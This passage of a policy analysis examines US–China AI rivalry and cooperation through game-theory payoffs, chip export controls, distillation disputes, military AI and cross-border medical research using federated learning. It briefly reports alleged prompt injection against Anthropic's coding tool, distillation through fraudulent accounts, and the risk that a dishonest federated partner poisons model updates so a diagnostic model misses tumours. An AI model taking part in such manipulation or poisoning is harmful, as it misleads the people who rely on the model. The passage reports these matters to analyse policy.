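| **Washington withholds** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

If both governments share, each can repair its systems and worries less about failures spreading from the other country. If only one shares, it reveals a weakness and gets nothing back. The other gets a warning without giving one, but it is still at risk from failures in its rival's unrepaired systems, so it receives 3 rather than 4.

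Let *p* be the probability that Beijing shares. Sharing is then worth 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*) to Washington, or 1 + 3*p*. Withholding is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Sharing is better when *p* is above 1/2. The same calculation applies to Beijing, with *p* as the probability that Washington shares, so each government's decision depends on what it expects of the other.

Now suppose the warnings also leak knowledge that helps the rival build better models, and this reduces the benefit of mutual sharing from 4 to 3.5. Washington should then share only if *p* is above 2/3. If the benefit falls to 3, Washington would do no better by sharing than by keeping quiet, even if it were certain that Beijing would share. In general, if mutual sharing is worth *R*, the threshold is 1/(*R* − 2).

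The risk ratings help to estimate *R*. A protocol that limits warnings to what the other side needs for a repair keeps *R* near 4. One that requires engineers to hand over a working attack or describe the inside of a model could push it towards 3. The leak may also affect the two countries unequally. If it harms only the United States, the US threshold rises to 2/3 while China's stays at 1/2. China could then sincerely offer an exchange that the United States would be right to refuse.

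Concern for relative gains also raises the threshold. Suppose each government subtracts *k* times its rival's advantage from its own payoff, as in the example of the tumour model. With the original numbers, the threshold becomes 1/2 + *k*, so sharing is never the better choice once *k* reaches 1/2. Even when both governments are equally exposed to a disaster, each can still fear that the other will take a warning and offer nothing in return.

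Game theorists call the original version of this game a stag hunt, after a story in Jean-Jacques Rousseau's *Discourse on Inequality*. Hunters can catch a stag only if they all take part, but each can catch a rabbit alone. The game has two equilibria, outcomes in which no hunter would do better by changing course alone. In one, everyone hunts the stag, and in the other, everyone hunts rabbits. The first is better for all of them, but a hunter who expects the others to leave should go after a rabbit.

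Babic and Wong (2026), in *Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race*, apply the stag hunt to US–China AI relations as a whole. They argue that a race needs a prize that only one side can enjoy at a time and that neither can easily keep from the other. AI models have the opposite properties, since OpenAI can refuse to serve Chinese users, and anyone can run DeepSeek's openly licensed models without taking them away from anyone else. The "stag" is partly avoiding mistakes, such as a military escalation caused by one country overestimating the other's threat, and partly the benefits of developing AI commercially.

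Babic and Wong's argument holds only if both governments value the joint outcome above anything they could gain by exploiting the other's cooperation. They also say that reaching this outcome would take trust and transparency. The assumption about payoffs is plausible for preventing mistakes, since neither side benefits from an accidental war. It is much less certain for commercial development, where the two countries' companies compete for the same customers. Both countries being able to run the same model does not show that the assumption holds, because two armies can both use a targeting system and still care whose is better.

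### Can both sides agree to slow down?

The decision to build a more powerful model may be a different game. *Artificial Superintelligence, Certainty of Doom, and the Logic of Selfishness* (Levinson, 2026) gives standard payoffs for the prisoner's dilemma, in which police question two suspects in separate cells. Each suspect gets 3 if both stay silent and 1 if both inform. If only one informs, the informer gets 5 and the other gets 0.

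In the AI version, silence corresponds to restraint in developing models, and informing corresponds to racing ahead. If Beijing restrains itself, Washington gets 5 by racing and only 3 by holding back. If Beijing races, Washington gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing is therefore better either way, although both would prefer mutual restraint to a mutual race. If *p* is now the probability that Beijing restrains itself, the advantage of racing is 1 + *p*. Greater trust in Beijing therefore makes racing more attractive to Washington, whereas it made sharing warnings more attractive.

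*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), a paper for the research organisation RAND, uses a single-round prisoner's dilemma to model the two countries' pursuit of AI with broad, human-like abilities. In the model, mutual cooperation produced the most economic growth, but the equilibrium was mutual sabotage. Capri (2026), in *Who will save the world from a US-China AI arms race?*, sees the same structure in military AI, where restraint would make both countries safer but each speeds up because it fears the other.

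The same technology can involve both a prisoner's dilemma and a stag hunt. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* uses nuclear weapons as an example. Suppose a country loses 1 by building them but can then take 2 from a rival that has none. If only one country builds, it gains 1 and its rival loses 2. If both build, each loses 1, so the decision to build is a prisoner's dilemma. Under certain assumptions, the decision to use the weapons is a stag hunt, because each side prefers peace as long as it expects the other to keep it. An agreement on the use of military AI might therefore hold even if an agreement not to develop it would fail.

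Repetition can also make restraint rational. Suppose the two countries face the same choice repeatedly, and each restrains itself until the other races, then races forever. With Levinson's payoffs, restraint is rational if the chance of another round is at least 1/2, because a government that races first gives up the benefits of later cooperation. But if one country could win a permanent advantage in a single round, there would be no later cooperation to lose.

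*A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, by Martin and Kelly (2026), argues that mutual restraint on frontier development is the rational choice for each state. This would be wrong in a single round with Levinson's payoffs, but it becomes right if racing is dangerous enough. Suppose that if either or both countries race, there is a probability *c* of a catastrophe that leaves both with 0. A country that races alone can then expect 5(1 − *c*), which is less than the 3 from mutual restraint if *c* is above 40 percent. At 50 percent, racing alone is worth 2.5 and a mutual race 0.5, so the prisoner's dilemma has become a stag hunt. Each country should then hold back if it thinks the other is more likely than not to do the same.

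*Nuclear fallacy*, from the Lowy Institute, an Australian foreign-policy think tank, argues that states would race anyway, because a catastrophe would hurt everyone but only the winner would enjoy supremacy, which makes it rational to ignore the risk. In the illustration, this is correct if each side expects the other to race, because 0.5 is better than 0, or if the prize is large enough. With a 50 percent chance of catastrophe, racing alone is worth more than mutual restraint if the prize is above 6. Martin and Kelly therefore need governments to believe that the danger is large compared with the prize, and some might not, for the reasons Lowy gives.

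Mutual restraint requires each government to believe that the other is holding back. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, states this condition explicitly, but argues that shared warning signs and enforceable brakes could provide that confidence without trust. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, argue that states can constrain frontier development in ways that allow verification, reporting and independent audits. This is the most technically demanding part of their case. In April 2025, Bucknall and colleagues judged that methods for verifying the use of AI chips were at an early stage, which is one reason to put joint research on verification ahead of a treaty that depends on it.

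The countries in the examples so far are equals, but a freeze would preserve America's lead. Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that Beijing will reject any deal that leaves it permanently in second place. Suppose mutual restraint is worth 3 to Washington but only 0.5 to Beijing, while a race is worth 1 to each. Verification would not persuade Beijing to accept that deal, because Beijing prefers the race even if it is certain that Washington would comply. Salib proposes changing the payoffs by threatening to restrict trade, a form of issue linkage.

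The argument depends partly on the size of the lead. An article in Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, argues that a truce makes more sense the closer the two sides are, since both would then acquire powerful AI at about the same time and neither could dominate the other. A freeze between near-equals would also answer Salib's objection, because it would leave China only slightly behind. Vagle (2026), in *Fear of China's AI Is the New Missile Gap*, argues that people who fear a slower pace would let China win are misreading China's capabilities. If he is right, Washington could risk slowing down somewhat even without a deal.

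University of Technology Sydney's *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (2026) argues that the United States has a security interest in AI safety even if it does not trust China, share its frontier models or slow its own development. The two countries can be in a stag hunt over warnings and a prisoner's dilemma over development at the same time, so they do not have to resolve the second before cooperating on the first. "AI safety" is therefore too broad to place in a single tier, since it can mean either incident reports or limits on training.

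### How beliefs about AI's future change the answer

*A Theory of International AI Coordination* argued in 2018 that the game two countries are playing depends on the benefits and harms they expect from AI. Those expectations vary widely, and Sullivan and Feldman (2026) show how much they affect policy in the Foreign Affairs essay *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*. Jake Sullivan was President Biden's national security adviser, and Tal Feldman is a law student who previously built AI systems in the US government.

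The essay poses three questions. Will AI progress lead to superintelligence, meaning AI that far outpaces humans and can improve itself, or will it be uneven and plateau for some time? Will breakthroughs be easy or hard for others to copy? Is China racing to the frontier, or concentrating on using AI widely and copying American advances later? Combining the answers gives eight possible worlds. A dash in the table means the essay gives no specific advice on chip controls for that world.

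| World | Superintelligence | Catching up | China racing | Restraint and risk | Chip controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | hard | yes | A deal with China is plausible but fragile; loss of control is a shared danger | As tight as the government can enforce |
| 2 | yes | hard | no | The United States can slow down by itself | Protect computing power, models and talent |
| 3 | yes | easy | yes | A deal is still hard to enforce but more viable | Useless if China has its own chips; otherwise they buy time |
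| 4 | yes | easy | no | Holding back is more attractive, but China might race in secret | – |
| 5 | no | hard | yes | The main concern is misuse in biology, cyber and war | Useful if they do not hinder American sales abroad |
| 6 | no | hard | no | Washington has time to focus on safety | – |
| 7 | no | easy | yes | The contest is over whose systems spread first | Less useful, and possibly harmful |
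| 8 | no | easy | no | The contest is over adoption, as it was with 5G phone networks | – |

Chips are the clearest example of an area that changes tiers. In World One they belong in the adversarial area, because selling them could help China win a lasting advantage. In World Seven China would soon copy American advances anyway, and Sullivan and Feldman suggest that the United States might do better to license safe versions of its systems widely, or publish them for anyone to use. Two officials who agree on every fact about a chip order could therefore still disagree about whether to approve it, because they assume different worlds.

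The case for restraint on frontier models also varies between worlds. In World Three the two countries would have a stronger reason to cooperate than in World One, because superintelligence that was easy to copy could soon reach terrorists and rogue states. Developing it first might also bring less benefit, since the lead would not last. But Sullivan and Feldman warn that even a short lead could leave the other side vulnerable.

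The prisoner's dilemma can show how sensitive the decision is to small differences in judgment. Suppose a country that races alone gets 5 if its lead lasts but only 2 if others quickly copy its work, and the other payoffs stay the same. If an official gives a lasting lead probability *q*, racing alone is worth 2 + 3*q*, which is more than the 3 from mutual restraint when *q* exceeds 1/3. Below that, restraint can be rational, given enough confidence in the other side. An official who puts *q* at 30 percent and a colleague who puts it at 40 percent would therefore be playing different games, and neither could easily prove the other wrong.

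Sullivan and Feldman advise governments to plan for the world they consider most likely and test each policy against the more dangerous ones. They prefer policies that work in several worlds, or that a government can reverse if its prediction turns out to be wrong. A protocol for incident warnings does well by this standard, since accidents and misuse are possible in all eight worlds and a government can stop sending warnings if its rival never does. Giving away advanced chips or model designs does badly, because the government cannot take the knowledge back.

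Sullivan and Feldman define success as lasting American advantage, so a Chinese version of their essay might give different advice for the same world. Policy can also affect which world arises. They note that American export controls can make catching up harder, and that Beijing's decision whether to race will depend partly on how hard it thinks catching up will be. Treating chips as adversarial could therefore help bring about the Chinese race it was meant to guard against, or persuade Beijing that racing is not worthwhile.

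## Which areas are left to rivalry, and when does competition become hostility?

The proposals that classify chips and frontier models leave them to rivalry, and none of the authors wants the two countries' armed forces to develop military AI together. But the official with the chip order from Shenzhen also needs to know whether the rivalry is competitive or adversarial. A competitor would sell the chips and use the revenue to build better ones, while an adversary would refuse the sale to hold China back. In late 2026, Washington and Beijing often place the same conduct in different tiers.

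### Advanced chips

Until January 2026, BIS, the US Commerce Department bureau that runs export controls, by default refused licences to sell the most powerful AI chips to China. President Trump began to relax this policy after meeting President Xi in October 2025. That December, he announced that Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, could sell its H200 to approved Chinese customers, with 25 percent of the proceeds going to the US government (ABC News, *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy*, 2026). BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) then introduced case-by-case review for the H200, its equivalents and weaker chips. The relaxation excluded Nvidia's more advanced Blackwell chips.

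According to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026), in its third quarter Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from its Hopper family, which includes the H200. In November the company told analysts that it was no longer shipping them and had left them out of its forecasts.

Meanwhile, BIS was closing two routes around the controls. A Chinese company could buy chips through a subsidiary abroad, or rent chips in a Malaysian data centre and train its models over the internet. In May, BIS issued guidance on subsidiaries. Rosenbaum and Levitt (2026), of the law firm Holland & Knight, explained that a seller needs a licence if the buyer or its ultimate parent is headquartered in China, wherever the buyer is located.

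A rule on renting computing power followed on 19 November. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's briefing *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), advanced chips now need a licence if they are for a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to Chinese-owned companies. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a risk that buyers will divert them. Qualifying buyers with American headquarters are exempt from the second requirement.

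Smuggling weakens all these controls. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) reports an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China. At roughly 1.5 kilowatts per chip, including cooling and the rest of the server, that is around a million chips, or a hundred times the Shenzhen order. Any estimate of a hidden trade is uncertain, but Nvidia now accepts that there is a problem. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told senators in December that he believes smugglers are moving computers that contain its chips, as PBS News reported in *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). Days earlier, Nvidia had said it would require companies that rent out its advanced chips to verify their users' identities and locations, according to *Nvidia touts new export control as Huang readies for US Congress hearings*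 (2026).

The United States also restricts sales of chip-making equipment, which makes it harder for China to replace the missing chips with its own. The November rule adds to the difficulty by giving chip factories fewer ways to show that an order from an unapproved designer is not for a restricted chip. Castellano (2026) argues in *U.S. Export Controls Create a $70 Billion Opening for Nvidia's Chinese Competitors* that the controls nevertheless help Huawei, Cambricon and other Chinese chip designers by removing their strongest rival from their home market. That is plausible, but customers alone cannot make Chinese chips competitive, because only a few companies in the world can manufacture such chips and the specialised memory they need is in short supply.

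### Security or containment?

The American argument for denying China chips is that China could use them to threaten the United States. BIS (2026) says the November rule is meant to stop sensitive technology from being "exploited in ways that threaten U.S. national security".

The best public evidence of Chinese military interest in American AI is a Reuters review of more than 80 Chinese papers and patents, published in AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026). Researchers in a military unit for intelligence and cyber warfare used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to summarise sensitive source code, then trained a Chinese model on the summaries so that it could run entirely inside military networks. Other military researchers used a similar training method, though not necessarily with American models, to add image recognition to drones and target recognition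 to equipment for simulated naval operations.

These papers show that an army can use a civilian AI product, but they are weaker evidence for chip controls. GPT-3.5 dates from 2022, and a small model on a drone needs little computing power. To stop this kind of research, Washington would have to restrict access to American models as well as chips.

Beijing argues that the controls are meant to keep China behind. In Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), the Ministry of Commerce accuses the United States of pursuing "technological hegemony and computing power monopoly". The best evidence for this comes from American policy. The November rule depends on where a customer has its headquarters, so it covers a Chinese medical company training a tumour detector as well as a company designing missiles. BIS's mission statement includes promoting "continued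 U.S. strategic technology leadership". The H200 arrangement is also hard to explain on security grounds alone, because giving the US government a quarter of the proceeds does not make the chips less useful to an army. BIS could reply that it cannot tell from outside what a customer is computing on a rented chip, and that a licence application at least lets it ask about the intended use.

The relative-gains formula makes the disagreement more precise. Suppose that when the United States refuses a chip order, it loses 2 in revenue and China loses 5 in progress. If the chips would do the United States no harm, refusing is worth −2 + 3*k* to Washington, so it makes sense only if *k*, the weight Washington puts on falling behind, is above 2/3. If selling the chips would also cause the United States an expected military harm of *s*, even a government with *k* = 0 would refuse when *s* was above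 2. In effect, Washington says that *s* is large, while Beijing says that *k* is. Both could be right, and the refusal alone doesn't show which motive is behind it.

### Frontier models and their customers

The contest to sell AI models worldwide is closer to ordinary competition. American companies mostly sell access to models that stay on their own servers, while Chinese companies publish many of theirs as open weights, which customers can run without relying on the developer. According to TechRadar, DeepSeek's models disrupted the market by rivalling ChatGPT at a much lower cost. A customer such as a bank in Jakarta benefits from having both kinds to choose from.

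Beijing considers the terms of this competition unfair. American companies can use Chinese open models, but Anthropic, for example, does not sell access to its Claude models in China or to companies that Beijing controls. In Xinhua's Chinese-language report on the ministry's statement, a spokesperson calls broad geographical restrictions in user agreements overbearing terms, imposed by companies that abuse their market position. But sellers in an ordinary market may usually choose their customers, and Anthropic has a security reason for its choice.

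Washington complains that Chinese developers built their models partly through distillation, which means training an AI model on the outputs of a stronger one. In 2026 the State Department sent a cable asking American diplomats to raise concerns with foreign governments about "adversaries' extraction and distillation" of American models. In warning other countries about what Washington regards as theft, the diplomats were also discouraging potential customers from choosing a Chinese product.

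Chip controls affect this market too. Suppose the bank wants to run its chosen model in a local data centre. An Indonesian operator now needs an American licence to buy advanced Nvidia chips, while an American cloud company in Jakarta may be exempt. If the operator also provides significant computing power to the Chinese bidder, it needs a licence for that reason too. The Chinese company could therefore lose the contract because of a security rule, even if the bank prefers its model. In announcing the rule, BIS also said that Washington wants to promote "the global adoption of American technology", which gives Beijing grounds to suspect that Washington would welcome this result.

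### Distillation

A 2024 project at Shanghai Jiao Tong University shows how distillation works. According to a Reuters investigation in AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), the researchers selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and translated them with another OpenAI model. They used 10,750 training examples in two languages to improve a model from the Chinese technology company Alibaba. Distillation cannot reproduce everything the stronger model can do, and it still requires computing power. But a developer can use one expensive answer many times, so the method appeals to companies that are short of chips.

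American companies complained before their government took up the issue. In February 2026, according to Lawfare, Anthropic said that Chinese laboratories had used 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate 16 million exchanges with Claude. That averages about 670 exchanges per account, few enough to look like a busy customer's normal use.

On 8 September, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. Stan (2026), in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, summarises the allegations:

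- DeepSeek had run organised campaigns against Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok models since late 2024.
- Moonshot AI took millions of exchanges from Claude and GPT for its Kimi models.
- Alibaba distilled Claude and GPT-5 to improve its Qwen models.
- MiniMax extracted records of models' reasoning and attempted prompt injection, the use of planted instructions to manipulate a model, against Anthropic's coding tool.
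- StepFun copied reasoning and coding abilities.
- Z.AI extracted billions of tokens, the small pieces of text that models process, from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus.

The agencies also disputed DeepSeek's training cost figure of $5.6 million, saying it left out the cost of data from malicious distillation. According to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models*, the agencies concluded that leaders in Beijing tacitly encourage the practice but do not direct it.

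The Ministry of Commerce replied the next day that distillation is a neutral technique companies everywhere use. It accused Washington of double standards, because some American companies had disclosed distilling Chinese models. The ministry had already said this in July, as CNA's *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples* (2026) reported. It also threatened "resolute countermeasures" if the United States used distillation as a pretext to suppress Chinese AI companies. Moonshot had separately denied building its Kimi K3 model through distillation.

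The two governments are partly arguing about different things. The American agencies accept that distillation can be legitimate, but object to the scale of the Chinese campaigns and the use of disguised traffic and false accounts. The ministry defends the technique, but defends the false accounts only indirectly, by calling the restrictions they evade unfair. The ministry's charge of double standards is weak on this point, since an American company doesn't need a false identity to learn from a model that its developer has published. But American developers are in an awkward position too, because authors, artists and media organisations are suing them for training on copyrighted work without permission.

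The law does not settle the dispute. CyberScoop calls the Chinese campaigns illegal distillation, while Reuters says distillation is not illegal. OpenAI and Anthropic both restrict the use of their models' outputs to train competitors, so a company can break its contract without breaking the law. At talks in Chengdu in July, American officials warned that some of the activity could be intellectual property theft. Chinese officials said they were open to acting in such cases but made no concrete commitments.

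The two sides also disagree about how much distillation has helped China. An American official told Reuters that it was the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, has argued that the advantage may not last as American companies improve their defences, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). Better defences would slow China considerably if distillation is the main reason for its progress, but would leave much of that progress intact if it is one factor among several.

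### Military AI

Military AI seems the easiest area to call adversarial, because its purpose includes being able to harm an enemy. Each government presents its own programme as defensive. AI is an important part of China's plan to modernise its armed forces by 2035, and the United States is speeding up its military use of AI to preserve its advantage. Each feels pressure to match the other's new systems.

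Qi Haotian's 2025 paper classed autonomous weapons as an area of contest. *China-U.S. Coopetition in AI's Military Applications* (Qi, 2026) gives a more mixed picture, in which the reasons for cooperation depend on the level at which armed forces use AI.

At the tactical level, AI helps drones navigate and shortens the time between spotting a target and firing at it. Competition is most direct here, and the effects of a failure are relatively limited, though they could spread. Across a theatre of war, AI combines intelligence from several services and helps commanders coordinate strikes. This could speed up fighting so much that an isolated clash becomes a wider war before commanders regain control.

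At the strategic level, AI could help one country find the other's nuclear forces. The weaker side might then fear that an attack would destroy its ability to retaliate, and feel pressure to use its weapons first. Leaders could also misread a crisis if they relied on flawed or manipulated AI advice. Both countries want a strategic advantage, but they also have a reason to cooperate because a mistake could be disastrous for both.

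Qi finds some common ground in existing policies. An American defence directive requires weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and China also calls for human control of military AI. But these are separate national policies, and either government can change its own. The two governments' main joint commitment is that humans must control nuclear weapons.

Qi's most practical suggestion is a military communication channel with the narrow purpose of establishing whether an AI system's strange behavior is real, faked or spreading. The two sides would leave the question of blame until later and first exchange the time of the incident, the sector affected, their confidence about who was responsible, any signs of deception, and the steps taken to contain it.

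A channel for checking strange events would be easier to agree on than limits on the weapons themselves, because it takes no weapon away from either side. China has far fewer nuclear weapons than the United States, so AI that finds hidden launchers threatens China more. Limits on such systems would therefore favour Beijing, and Washington might refuse them if it is concerned with relative gains. Qi acknowledges that recognising a common danger is not enough to overcome suspicion, partly because both countries hope to use AI to improve their position as well as protect it.

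### Signs that competition has become hostile

The definitions of the tiers suggest three signs of hostility: an attempt to deny the other side a capability, an attempt to harm it, and the absence of limits that both accept. In late 2026 the four areas look like this:

| Area | Attempt to deny | Attempt to harm | Limits both accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Chips** | Yes, by the United States | Disputed | None |
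| **Sale of frontier models** | Partly, through American limits on access | No clear case | None specific to AI |
| **Distillation** | Yes, through American efforts to block it | Disputed | None, though China says it is open to acting on theft |
| **Military AI** | Yes | Yes, in preparing for a possible war | Human control of nuclear weapons |

The way a government writes its rules gives some evidence of an intent to deny. A government that refuses chips to missile designers but sells them to medical companies is trying to prevent a particular use, while one that refuses both is trying to hold back the country. By this standard, the January relaxation moved the H200 towards the competitive tier, and the November rule moved rented computing power towards the adversarial one, though it is not a ban because BIS can still grant licences.

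Intent to harm is clearest when one side interferes with the other's systems. A company that queries a model under a false name copies some of its abilities, but the model still works normally for everyone else. MiniMax's alleged attempt to manipulate Anthropic's coding tool would be more hostile, even if it involved far fewer messages. Purpose also matters, since training a targeting system on a model's answers is more threatening than training a customer-service assistant on them.

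Agreed limits are the easiest of the three for governments to change. For example, they could agree that companies may learn from any openly licensed model but may not use false identities to access a closed one. Distillation would continue, and a company that cheated would break a rule its own government had accepted. The Chengdu talks suggest that Beijing might discuss such a rule, though it would probably want fewer geographical restrictions in return.

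A change in who handles a dispute can be another warning sign. If Anthropic closes a fraudulent account, the dispute remains commercial. China's Ministry of Commerce objected that Washington had used its security agencies to protect particular companies' interests. An analyst quoted by ASIS International, a professional association for security managers, says that Washington increasingly sees technology competition with China "less as a matter of innovation, and more as one of national security".

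How BIS applies the November rule will be better evidence of American intentions. According to AIAIAI.FYI, data centres have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence or cut off access. If BIS licenses the centres that serve Chinese banks and medical companies but refuses those that serve weapons makers, the security argument will look stronger. If it refuses nearly all, Beijing's charge of containment will be hard to dispute.

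## Could the two countries work together on AI for medicine and science?

American and Chinese scientists have worked together on medicine for more than 45 years, mostly without AI. *The U.S.-China Science and Technology Cooperation Agreement Is Not Yet Obsolete*, a commentary from the Washington think tank CSIS, lists a study that helped prevent millions of birth defects, flu monitoring that improved the seasonal vaccine, and efforts to contain HIV in China. The United States and the Soviet Union likewise worked together against smallpox, even though their conflict was deeper. The scientific case for adding AI is strong, but both governments now restrict the data that the most useful projects would need.

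### Kinds of joint work

"Medicine and science" covers very different activities, and they differ most in what each country would have to hand over.

| Project | What the partners would do | What would cross the border |
|---|---|---|
| Shared disease datasets | Pool scans, records or gene sequences | Patient data |
| Shared diagnostic model | Train one model in hospitals in both countries | Model updates |
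| Trials of diagnostic tools | Test the same tool on patients in both countries | Test results |
| Drug discovery | Use AI to propose molecules, then test them in laboratories | Designs and results, often trade secrets |
| Outbreak detection | Look for unusual clusters of illness | Case counts, sometimes virus samples or sequences |
| Weather and materials | Train models on physical measurements | Measurements and software |

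Testing diagnostic AI in both countries can reveal flaws that testing in one might miss. A model developed at a Boston hospital may have learned quirks of the scanners there, or patterns common only among Boston patients. A trial at a Shanghai hospital could expose this before doctors there relied on the model, and neither hospital would have to release its records.

Outbreak detection needs little personal data either, since a sudden rise in pneumonia shows up in daily case counts. The difficulty is political, because a country that reports an outbreak early may face travel bans and blame.

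### Training a model without moving the records

The Boston and Shanghai hospitals could build their tumour model without pooling their scans. The method is called federated learning, and it works in rounds:

1. The hospitals agree on a model design and a common way of labelling scans. A coordinating server sends each of them the same starting model, which is a long list of numbers.
2. Each hospital trains its copy on its own scans, which changes the numbers slightly.
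3. Each hospital sends the changed numbers to the server and keeps the scans.
4. The server averages the two sets of numbers, giving more weight to the hospital with more scans.
5. The server sends the average back, and the hospitals repeat the process until the model stops improving on scans they have held back for testing.

Suppose one of the numbers starts at 0.50. Boston trains on 6,000 scans and moves it to 0.60, while Shanghai trains on 4,000 and moves it to 0.45. The new value is (6,000 × 0.60 + 4,000 × 0.45) / 10,000, or 0.54. Both hospitals start the next round from there, so each benefits from the other's scans without seeing them.

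The numbers still contain information about the scans. Researchers have reconstructed recognisable training images from such updates, especially when a participant trained on only a few images at a time. One defence is secure aggregation, a form of encryption that lets the server see only the combined result. That fails with two hospitals, because each can subtract its own contribution and recover the other's, so the project would need more members, perhaps including a hospital in Singapore. Another defence is to add random noise to the updates, which makes the model somewhat less accurate.

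Federated learning also offers little protection against a dishonest partner, who could send updates that teach the model to miss certain tumours. The hospitals would have to test the finished model independently. Federated learning doesn't solve the relative-gains problem either, because both countries end up with the model.

### How much they already do together

Chinese scientists overtook the British in 2015 as the most frequent foreign co-authors of American researchers. CSIS reports that joint publications have fallen since 2018, when the US Justice Department launched its China Initiative, a campaign against economic espionage that led to investigations of many scientists of Chinese origin. The pandemic also reduced contact, but it probably does not fully explain the decline, because Chinese collaboration with the European Union kept growing.

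Growth in joint US–China AI papers slowed later. Stanford University's AI Index reported in 2023 that the yearly number of these papers had roughly quadrupled since 2010 and was about 2.5 times that of the next pair of countries, Britain and China. But from 2020 to 2021 the number rose by only 2.1 percent, the smallest yearly increase in that period. These figures cover all AI research, so they are only a rough guide to medical AI.

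### What American law allows

The main official framework is the science and technology agreement that the two countries first signed in 1979. On 13 December 2024, they renewed it for five years from 27 August 2024. *Sino-U.S. Tech Pact Renewed* (Lan, 2024) reports that it still covers climate, geology, and the collection of influenza and air-quality data, but excludes critical and emerging technologies such as AI. *US and China Narrow Scope of S&T Cooperation Agreement* (McKenzie, 2024) adds that it now covers only basic research. It also applies only to work between the two governments. The agreement could therefore support health agencies in exchanging flu data, but not in training an AI model on that data, and it does not cover two hospitals working together on their own.

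A second obstacle is a Justice Department rule that restricts transactions giving China access to Americans' sensitive data in bulk. The rule began under President Biden and took effect under President Trump on 8 April 2025, so a change of party may not remove it. "Bulk" means genomes from more than 100 people or health records from more than 10,000, even if the data are anonymous or encrypted. According to Harvard Medical School's *Regulatory and Policy Changes*, the rule forbids data brokerage with China, which broadly means selling data, licensing access to it or similar commercial dealings. A free exchange between universities may fall outside that definition, but the hospitals' project looks more commercial because they plan to split costs and decide who may sell the model.

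Federated learning would not automatically solve this problem. In the rule's examples, licensing a chatbot to a Chinese company is a violation if the seller should know that the chatbot can reproduce the health data used to train it. The hospitals would need to show that their tumour model could not reproduce its training data.

The National Institutes of Health, the largest public funder of biomedical research, barred institutions in China from its controlled-access data repositories starting 4 April 2025 (NIH, 2025). The repositories include data on cancer, Alzheimer's disease and adolescent brain development, and the ban also ended projects already under way, according to Fierce Biotech's *NIH blocks researchers in China, Russia and other countries from multiple databases*.

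That October, NIH also barred the institutions it funds from sending Americans' blood, tissue and other samples to China. NIH (2025) applies the ban "regardless of identifiability", so it covers samples even after patients' names are removed. It allows narrow exceptions, for example when a patient asks for a sample to go to China for their own treatment. NIH treats most foreign co-authorship as a sign that significant work took place abroad, which brings a project under its special rules for international grants.

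Universities are adding their own precautions. The Daily Bruin's *UCLA to limit data sharing with 'countries of concern'* (October 2026) reported that the University of California, Los Angeles would review the data its researchers share with such countries.

The BIOSECURE Act, which became law in December 2025 as part of the annual defence bill, stops federal agencies, their contractors, and recipients of federal grants and loans from buying or using equipment or services from "biotechnology companies of concern" (Goodwin, 2025). The White House budget office, OMB, must publish the first list of these companies by December 2026, and had apparently not done so by early that month. The list will include any biotechnology company that the Pentagon classes as a Chinese military company, according to Baker McKenzie's *The BIOSECURE Act Becomes Law* (2026).

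Under the ban's timetable, OMB has 180 days after the list to issue guidance, regulators then have a year to rewrite the procurement rules, and the restrictions apply to contracts signed 60 to 90 days later (Morrison Foerster, 2025). If OMB and the regulators use all the time available, the restrictions will begin in late summer 2028.

The Pentagon added WuXi AppTec, a Shanghai company that develops and makes drugs for other firms, to its list of Chinese military companies in June 2026. A federal judge blocked the decision in August, and the Pentagon removed the company in November, according to Yicai Global's *US DOD Removes WuXi AppTec From 'Chinese Military Company' List* (2026). The listing mattered a great deal to WuXi AppTec because American clients provide 72 percent of its revenue. But the Pentagon can still list the company again, according to Zhang's *WuXi AppTec removed from US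 military company list after court order* (2026).

Several further American restrictions were still pending in early December 2026:

- **Federal research grants.** In May OMB proposed limits on foreign collaboration, citing as a model the law that stops scientists from using NASA money for bilateral work with China. China Daily's *Proposed US rule triggers fears of research decoupling* (2026) reports that the Senate passed a stopgap spending measure blocking the rule until 11 December.
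- **National Science Foundation grants.** NSF's *Prohibition on Collaborations with Restricted Entities* announced in July that scientists would no longer be able to use its grants for work with organisations on US restricted lists. The ban will begin with new grant guidance, which was open for comment until 27 November.
- **NIH data.** A draft policy would put more data from research participants under controlled access. The comment period closed in March, and NIH has not issued a final version.
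- **Investment.** In October the Trump administration included biotechnology in proposed rules on American investment in China.

The OMB proposal would affect the most projects, including those that involve no patients. In *How Trump's "America First" Administration Could Shut U.S. Scientists Out* (Song, 2026), scientists warned that it could hurt research on childhood cancers, maternal health and particle physics. The proposal drew nearly 500,000 public comments. The Washington Post analysed 50,000 of them and found that at least 88 percent were opposed. But there is also pressure for tighter control. In October, Congress's auditors at the GAO called in *Research Security* for NIH to manage the risk of foreign interference better.

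### What Chinese law allows

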